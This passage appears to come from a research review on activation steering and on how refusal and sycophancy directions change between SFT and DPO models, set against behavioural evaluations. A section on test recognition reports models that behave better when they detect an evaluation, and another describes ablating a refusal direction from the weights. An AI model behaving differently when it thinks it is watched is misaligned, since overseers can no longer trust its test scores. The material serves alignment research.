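An axis with variance $r$ keeps a fraction $r/(r+\lambda)$ of its length. With $\lambda = 1$, an axis with variance 9 keeps 90% and one with variance 1 keeps 50%. A rank-one version keeps only the axis with the largest variance.

They applied these filters while five chat models generated text on sentiment, politics and depression. A judge model compared each steered reply with the unsteered reply from the same chat model and picked the one that expressed the input's position more strongly. The table shows how often the judge picked the steered reply.

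| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Eight examples in the prompt | 75.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.4 |
| Rank-one filter | 50.1 |
| Full filter | 47.1 |
| Adding the average of both sides | 14.4 |
| Adding the difference of means | 13.4 |
| Amplifying along the difference of means | 11.8 |

The rank-one filter did slightly better than the full one, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the vectors' poor results. Adding the same vector to every input can't fully explain them either, because the method in the last row also adapts to each input, by stretching activations along the difference of means, and it did worst. The rank-one filter uses a different axis, the one with the largest overall variance, and the choice of axis may matter as much as the operation. Ties also counted as failures, so a vector too weak to change the text noticeably would score badly even if it pointed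 the right way.

A separate test on stored activations supports the simple account better. Adding the difference of means strengthened the evidence for one side and weakened it for the other by the same amount. Amplifying the activations along the same direction strengthened the evidence for both sides on average in every setting. The direction was adequate in this test, and the results differed because of the operation.

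This advantage applies only to tasks that need both sides strengthened. Reducing sycophancy means moving flattering replies towards candid ones, and amplification would push the flattering replies further away. A constant vector in the candid direction is still a sensible choice for that task.

Conceptors can also capture differences that don't affect the means. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues prove that the full filter for a contrast is the average of the filters for its two sides, plus one term for the difference between the sides' means and another for the difference between their covariances. The covariance term can involve several dimensions even if the means coincide. Suppose candid replies vary little along some axis, while flattering ones vary widely because some gush and others defer politely. The difference of means along that axis could be zero before and after tuning, even if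 tuning removed one kind of flattery and toned down the other.

### Testing for more than one dimension

The easiest way to check whether one direction captures a concept is to estimate a direction on each dataset and test it on all the others, as Baez and colleagues did for two kinds of sycophancy. Poor transfer suggests that one direction is not enough, though differences in writing style can also cause it. Good transfer is less informative, because two directions can be 30 degrees apart and still classify each other's texts well. Running the same checks in the SFT and DPO models shows whether preference tuning has brought the datasets' directions closer together.

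Agreement between subgroups is more sensitive. Scale the directions for $K$ topics or kinds of statement to length one and stack them as rows. If every pair has the same cosine $c \geq 0$, the stable rank is

$$\operatorname{sr} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,c}$$

The stable rank is 1 for five identical directions and 5 for five perpendicular ones. Sampling error raises it. If five subgroups share the same direction but the noise ceiling is 0.5, the stable rank is 1.67 instead of 1. The cosines between subgroups therefore need the same split-half correction as cosines between models, and small subgroups may be too noisy to use.

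A researcher can also remove one direction and train a new linear probe on what remains. As with erasure, the result may depend only on how the direction was estimated. However many dimensions the concept uses, the new probe always fails after removal of the difference of means and often succeeds after removal of a logistic regression direction. The test is informative if the researcher removes the combined difference of means and then trains a separate probe within each subgroup. In the truth example, probes trained on affirmative and on negated statements would both still succeed along $t_P$, but with opposite signs.

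To compare whole subspaces, one needs principal angles. Let the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of $k$ dimensions. The singular values of $U_A^\top U_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$. The smallest angle is between the two closest directions that the subspaces contain, and each further angle comes from the closest pair at right angles to the earlier ones. Averaging the squared cosines gives a single measure of overlap:

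$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\,\|U_A^\top U_B\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i$$

Suppose a concept occupies a plane in both models, and tuning keeps one axis of the plane fixed and turns the other by 60 degrees, out of the original plane. The principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees, and the overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. If the difference of means lies along the fixed axis in both models, the cosine between its directions before and after tuning is 1, so detecting the change requires the second angle.

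Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $k/d$, which is 0.005 for 20 dimensions out of 4,096. Real activations have a few dominant axes that most concepts share, so the overlap with an unrelated concept is a better baseline. In Llama 3.1 8B, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found an overlap of 0.32 between 20-dimensional subspaces for sentiment and depression, and 0.10 between those for sentiment and politics. An overlap of 0.10 between an SFT and a DPO model's sycophancy subspaces would be 20 times the random level, but no higher than the overlap between two different concepts in one model. The researcher should also measure the upper limit by comparing subspaces estimated from two halves of the texts in the same model. $k$ should be fixed before comparing the models, since axes that capture mostly noise will differ between any two estimates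 and lower the overlap.

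## Directions compared with behavioural evaluations

Researchers who find that preference tuning has weakened a sycophancy direction usually want to know whether the model now flatters users less. They can't tell from measuring the direction, because the measurement covers only the model's activations on the chosen texts or its response to steering. A behavioural evaluation measures the replies themselves, but only on the test prompts, and it doesn't show what produced those replies. If the two disagree, the error may be in the behavioural score rather than the direction.

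### Errors in behavioural scores

The cheapest way to score refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I can't". Suppose the scorer catches a share $s$ of real refusals and wrongly flags a share $f$ of other replies. If the true refusal rate is $r$, the measured rate is

$$R = s\,r + f\,(1 - r)$$

If $s$ and $f$ stay fixed, the measured difference between two checkpoints is smaller than the true difference but has the same sign. However, training can change $s$ by changing how a model words its refusals. With $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a fall in $s$ from 0.98 to 0.80 lowers the measured refusal rate from 89% to 73%, even though the model refuses as often as before.

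*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,000 replies with both a phrase list and a judge model to see how much the scoring method matters. The phrase list labelled 63.1% of the replies as refusals and the judge 58.6%. The two methods agreed on 92.4% of replies, so the list must have flagged about 180 replies that the judge didn't, and missed about 45 that the judge flagged. In most of the disagreements, the reply gave a warning and then complied. The researchers checked about a fifth of the disagreements and found that the judge was right in every case they checked.

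Two methods of scoring refusals can agree on almost every reply and still give different estimates of a small effect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, a phrase list and a trained classifier agreed on 97–99% of replies. Averaged over five benchmarks, they gave similar estimates of how much one kind of pretraining data protected refusal (9.3 and 8.2 percentage points). But on AdvBench alone, the phrase list gave an estimate of 3.1 points and the classifier gave 1.4.

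Judge models have weaknesses too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A judge can also apply its rubric correctly but miss problems that the rubric doesn't cover. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy but slightly more "wet blanket" (excessively discouraging) replies. A test that counts only flattery would miss the second change.

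Forced-choice questions don't need a judge, since the researcher can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. But the model's answer may depend on the order of the options. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered Qwen3 4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time, yet the model chose the ten-year option 47–53% of the time. It was mostly choosing by position, so the near-even split isn't evidence of indifference. A forced-choice score also depends on a single token, so it can't detect that steering has ruined a model's prose.

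A refusal rate depends on the rest of the prompt as well as on the model. Pythia 12B refused far more often when the prompt described a polite assistant.

### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, but in only 2% of tests that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of them, its test score is

$$0.6 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 5.2\%$$

Training that raises recognition to 90% lowers the score to 2.8%, even if the model's behaviour in real use stays the same. The behavioural score alone doesn't show whether this drop reflects a real improvement.

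Anthropic has measured internal representations alongside behaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises the findings that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during post-training and that sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations activated more often. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also describes experiments that inhibit these representations, in scenarios designed to tempt the model and in longer simulated audits. With these representations inhibited, the model mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more, according to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, from the news site Transformer. Even so, it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

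The intervention makes this stronger evidence than a correlation between two rising trends. It suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. But suppressing features can also disrupt a model generally, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret without comparing it with the effect of suppressing unrelated features. The measurements also cover all of post-training, so they can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

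For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic again inhibited representations of evaluation awareness and compared models internally. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also estimated how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it. This estimate is useful because a model's comments about being tested are a poor guide to what it represents. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase more to extra refusals and new ways of wording them than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests.

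Comments about being tested are significantly more frequent in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and its internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Yet Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour. A model can represent a distinction without acting on it much, so finding this one in its activations isn't enough to dismiss its test scores.

### Four combinations of results

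In the table, an internal measurement can be a direction's angle, the separation or average position of activations along it, or the direction's effect on output.

| Internal measurement | Behaviour | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | During post-training, evaluation features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more active and the model became more aware of tests | The two are associated, but only an intervention can show that one affects the other |
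| Changed | Unchanged | In OLMo 2 1B, ablation removed far more refusals after DPO than after SFT, though both checkpoints refused nearly all harmful prompts | The refusal test missed a difference that could matter under intervention |
| Unchanged | Changed | Glass and colleagues removed a refusal direction from a model's weights, and refusal returned while the edit stayed in place | The behaviour can change without a change in the quantity measured |
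| Unchanged | Unchanged | Two models in *Similar Models Learn Differently* refused about equally often after SFT, and a refusal direction did not clearly separate them | These tests found no difference, but the models may still respond differently to further training |

The OLMo 2 result comes from Labunets. The comparison of ORPO and SFT in Llama 3.1 8B comes close to the third combination, since attacks succeeded far less often after ORPO than after SFT, although the two refusal directions were fairly similar. The two examples with unchanged measurements need a closer look because neither study made the measurements of a refusal direction before and after DPO that a full comparison requires.

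### Refusal returned but the edit remained

Glass and colleagues started from five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They estimated each model's refusal direction $\hat d$ and built its ablation into the weights. If $W$ is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

$$W \;\rightarrow\; W - \hat d\,\hat d^\top W$$

After this edit, the matrix's output has no component along $\hat d$ for any input. The researchers applied the full edit to the three Llama models and a partial edit, whose strength varied by layer, to Qwen and SOLAR. They then trained copies of each edited model with either SFT or RLHF and measured how many of 100 harmful requests each copy refused.

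| Model | Original (%) | After the edit (%) | After SFT (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

SFT brought back much of the refusal behaviour, although only about 0.1% of its 262,144 training examples were refusals. Yet training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, including runs with a second edit that shortened replies. SFT changed the weights more along $\hat d$ than along random directions, but the new pattern was almost perpendicular to the one the edit had removed.

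Part of the edit's effect on SOLAR appears to have survived SFT. After SFT, the edited copy's refusal rate was 62%, 17 points below the 79% of an unedited copy given the same training. Without this control, the effect would seem to have been lost entirely, because the unedited copy's rate before SFT was 60%.

The difference between the SFT and RLHF columns doesn't show that RLHF generally undoes such edits less than SFT does. The two runs used different data, and SFT ran for more than twice as many steps with a learning rate ten times as high. RLHF also learns from replies the model writes itself, and a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reward.

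Glass and colleagues measured weights, not activations, so their results don't show whether refusal now uses a different direction. They suspect that the old direction no longer controls refusal but say they haven't tested this. In Qwen and SOLAR, the partial edit left some of the old component in place, and changes in earlier layers could give it stronger inputs. The next step is to estimate a new refusal direction in each fine-tuned model, compare it with the old one, and ablate each separately. If only ablating the new one removes refusals, refusal has moved to the new direction. If neither ablation removes them, refusal may depend on several directions.

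Whatever the mechanism, a developer who checked only whether the edit was still in the weights would have found it intact in models that had gone back to refusing most harmful requests.

### Models that matched until DPO

*Similar Models Learn Differently* compares branches of one partly trained OLMo 2 1B model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the number that came before. These tokens were ordinary web text for one branch and safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them) for another. After identical SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch refused 88.2%.

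The same DPO training then lowered refusal by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. A gap also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach both branches to find greatest common divisors. The branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. Safety text gave much less protection when ordinary web text followed it.

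The six branches weren't perfectly matched after SFT, since their F statistic of 3.3 is just above the usual 5% threshold of about 3.1 for three runs of each branch. But the differences were small, and the safety branch started slightly lower than the web branch, so a higher starting point can't explain why it refused more after DPO.

The available internal measurements don't explain it either. DPO changed the weights of both branches by the same relative amount and shifted their activations by similar amounts. Projecting activations onto a refusal direction did not cleanly separate the branches. This was a brief check on a single pair of runs, so it is weak evidence that their refusal directions were the same. Measuring the angle between the two directions, or running an ablation test in both branches, might have found a difference.

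Behavioural scores could hide such a difference because they saturate. If one model's log-odds of refusing a typical harmful prompt are 4 and another's are 7, they refuse 98% and 99.9% of the time, a difference few tests could detect. If further training lowers both log-odds by 5, the refusal rates fall to 27% and 88%. The study didn't measure these log-odds, so this is only a possible explanation, but it would be easy to check from the probabilities of the first tokens of each reply.

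The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and a harm classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' replies were, so the retained refusals weren't purely an improvement in safety.

### How reliably steering changes behaviour

Comparisons between directions and behaviour often depend on steering, and steering can fail even in the model that supplied the vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, documented this on 40 datasets of two-choice questions. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour,

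$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token. They defined steerability as the slope of $m$ against steering strength. On several datasets, steering moved nearly half of the questions in the wrong direction.

Part of the variation came from the format. Although the datasets balanced the answer letters, models were easier to steer towards the desired answer when it had a particular letter, and that letter depended on the dataset. Balancing the training examples keeps the letter out of the average vector, but it can't make the model respond equally to the vector regardless of which letter the desired answer has.

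Vectors also transferred better between prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both. If the same is true between models, a base model's sycophancy vector might fail in a tuned model partly because the two behave differently before steering, even if the sycophancy direction hasn't rotated.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied why steering works poorly for some datasets, using the Llama 2 7B Chat experiments that Braun's thesis also describes. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. If the effects on individual questions are normally distributed, a share of one third means that the average effect is only 0.43 times their standard deviation. Reporting only the average would leave out most of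 what steering does to individual prompts.

Steering was more reliable when the two classes were well separated and when the individual difference vectors pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that a single added vector is too simple for behaviours that a model represents nonlinearly. Nonlinearity could explain scattered difference vectors, but a dataset that mixes several behaviours would also produce them.

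The vectors from different kinds of prompt steered about equally well, but their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling error can't explain the low values, because repeated estimates from the same kind of prompt had cosines above 0.99 with 200 to 500 examples. If one such vector had come from an SFT model and another from a DPO model, a researcher could easily have mistaken a low cosine for an important effect of training.

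In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B's free responses towards 50 behaviours, from sycophancy to impersonating Marie Curie, and found essentially no correlation between separation and steering success ($r = -0.045$). This is good evidence against a strong relationship with their measure of separation, but it doesn't refute the finding of Braun and colleagues, which it seems to contradict. Bas and Novak describe separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. Neither is the same as $d'$, which takes the spread within each class into account. With 50 behaviours, the result is also compatible with true correlations of roughly −0.3 to 0.2.

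The results on steering strength are more useful for comparing models. As strength increased, trait scores rose, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. If a vector has less effect on a DPO model than on an SFT model at the same strength, the DPO model may be less responsive to the vector, or its trait score may already have passed its peak.

Steering that works on one task may not work on another. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) estimated vectors for 36 writing preferences in two models. They tuned the layer and strength on the same kinds of question they had used to estimate the vectors, then applied the vectors to summaries and emails. The effect was much weaker there for many preferences, including second-person narration and the use of headers, but stronger for the style of a tweet.

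Some of these differences may come from the scoring. The original questions and the writing tasks had different judges, rubrics and scales, so a drop in score can reflect a stricter judge as well as a weaker vector. Using five of the original questions to choose the best layer and strength also makes scores on the original set somewhat too high. Scoring both sets of replies with the same judge would test transfer better.

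### Reading and steering a preference about time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that a concept can be easy to read at a layer where it is hard to steer. Their linear probes distinguished short-term from long-term options in Qwen3 4B best at layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy. Steering was weak at that layer and worked best at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, it raised the log-odds of a long-term answer from 0.17 to 1.39, or the probability from about 54% to 80%.

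A likely reason is that the signal at layer 26 comes too late. Patching experiments showed that the attention component in layer 24 had an especially large effect on the choice. A vector added at layer 22 can influence that component, but one added at layer 26 can't. A researcher who chose the layer by probe accuracy could therefore conclude that the model doesn't use the concept, when the model has used it in an earlier layer.

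Probes in much the same layers also predicted how reliable a chain of reasoning was, with about 95% accuracy, so high accuracy wasn't specific to this concept either. The two kinds of probe weren't detecting the same thing, because their directions were perpendicular.

The preference itself was hard to pin down from behaviour. Without a deadline, the model's choices were stable when the options changed places, but with a deadline they mostly followed position. In a standard questionnaire, the models tested were more patient than people. The usual formula for how people value a delayed reward is

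$$V = \frac{\text{reward}}{1 + kt}$$

with $t$ in days. At the human control value of $k = 0.013$, a reward of $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 now. The models' values of $k$ were below 0.005, which makes it worth more than $67. Letting the models reason before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient but an 8-billion-parameter one more so. "The model's time preference" is therefore not a fixed quantity against which one can check a direction. The same direction might predict choices well on the questions without deadlines and fail on those with them, because position would determine most of the answers.

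These results come from a single stage of one model, so they don't show how preference tuning affects the direction. They suggest, however, that a comparison between SFT and DPO checkpoints should test steering at several layers in each. If tuning moved the decision a few layers earlier, steering at the old layer would have less effect even if the direction stayed the same.

### What agreement would require

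A direction should count as a measure of sycophancy only if changes along it predict changes in sycophantic replies that the researcher hasn't yet seen. The test prompts must be separate from those used to estimate the direction or to choose the layer and strength. They should also include a different kind of task. For example, a direction estimated from short questions might be tested on feedback about essays, with the same judge scoring the replies in both cases.

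The effect of steering should grow steadily as the strength increases from zero, and reverse when the vector is reversed. Strong steering damages the text, so the slope at low strengths is a better basis for comparing two checkpoints than the score at one high strength. Researchers should report coherence at every strength. Where the behaviour is very rare or very common, they should report log-odds as well as rates.

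Random vectors of the same length show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all, which can vary by model. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which changes refusal by rotating activations within a plane, a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models but caused erratic changes in Qwen 2.5 3B. A handful of random vectors isn't enough, because a concept vector that is no different from them would still have the largest effect 1 time in 20 with 19 controls, and more often with fewer. Vectors for unrelated concepts are also worth including because they are a stricter test than random ones.

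Finally, the researcher should write down the predictions before scoring any replies. With one SFT model, one DPO model and one behaviour, a random guess about whether the behaviour will increase or decrease is right half the time. With ten independent behaviours, random guessing would get nine or more right about 1% of the time. Real traits tend to rise and fall together, so the true probability is higher. The correlations reported for persona vectors need the same caution. Predicting which individual prompts will show a change in behaviour is a stricter test. The predictions should also be more accurate than ones based on the SFT model's replies alone, because otherwise measuring the direction adds nothing to the behavioural evaluation.
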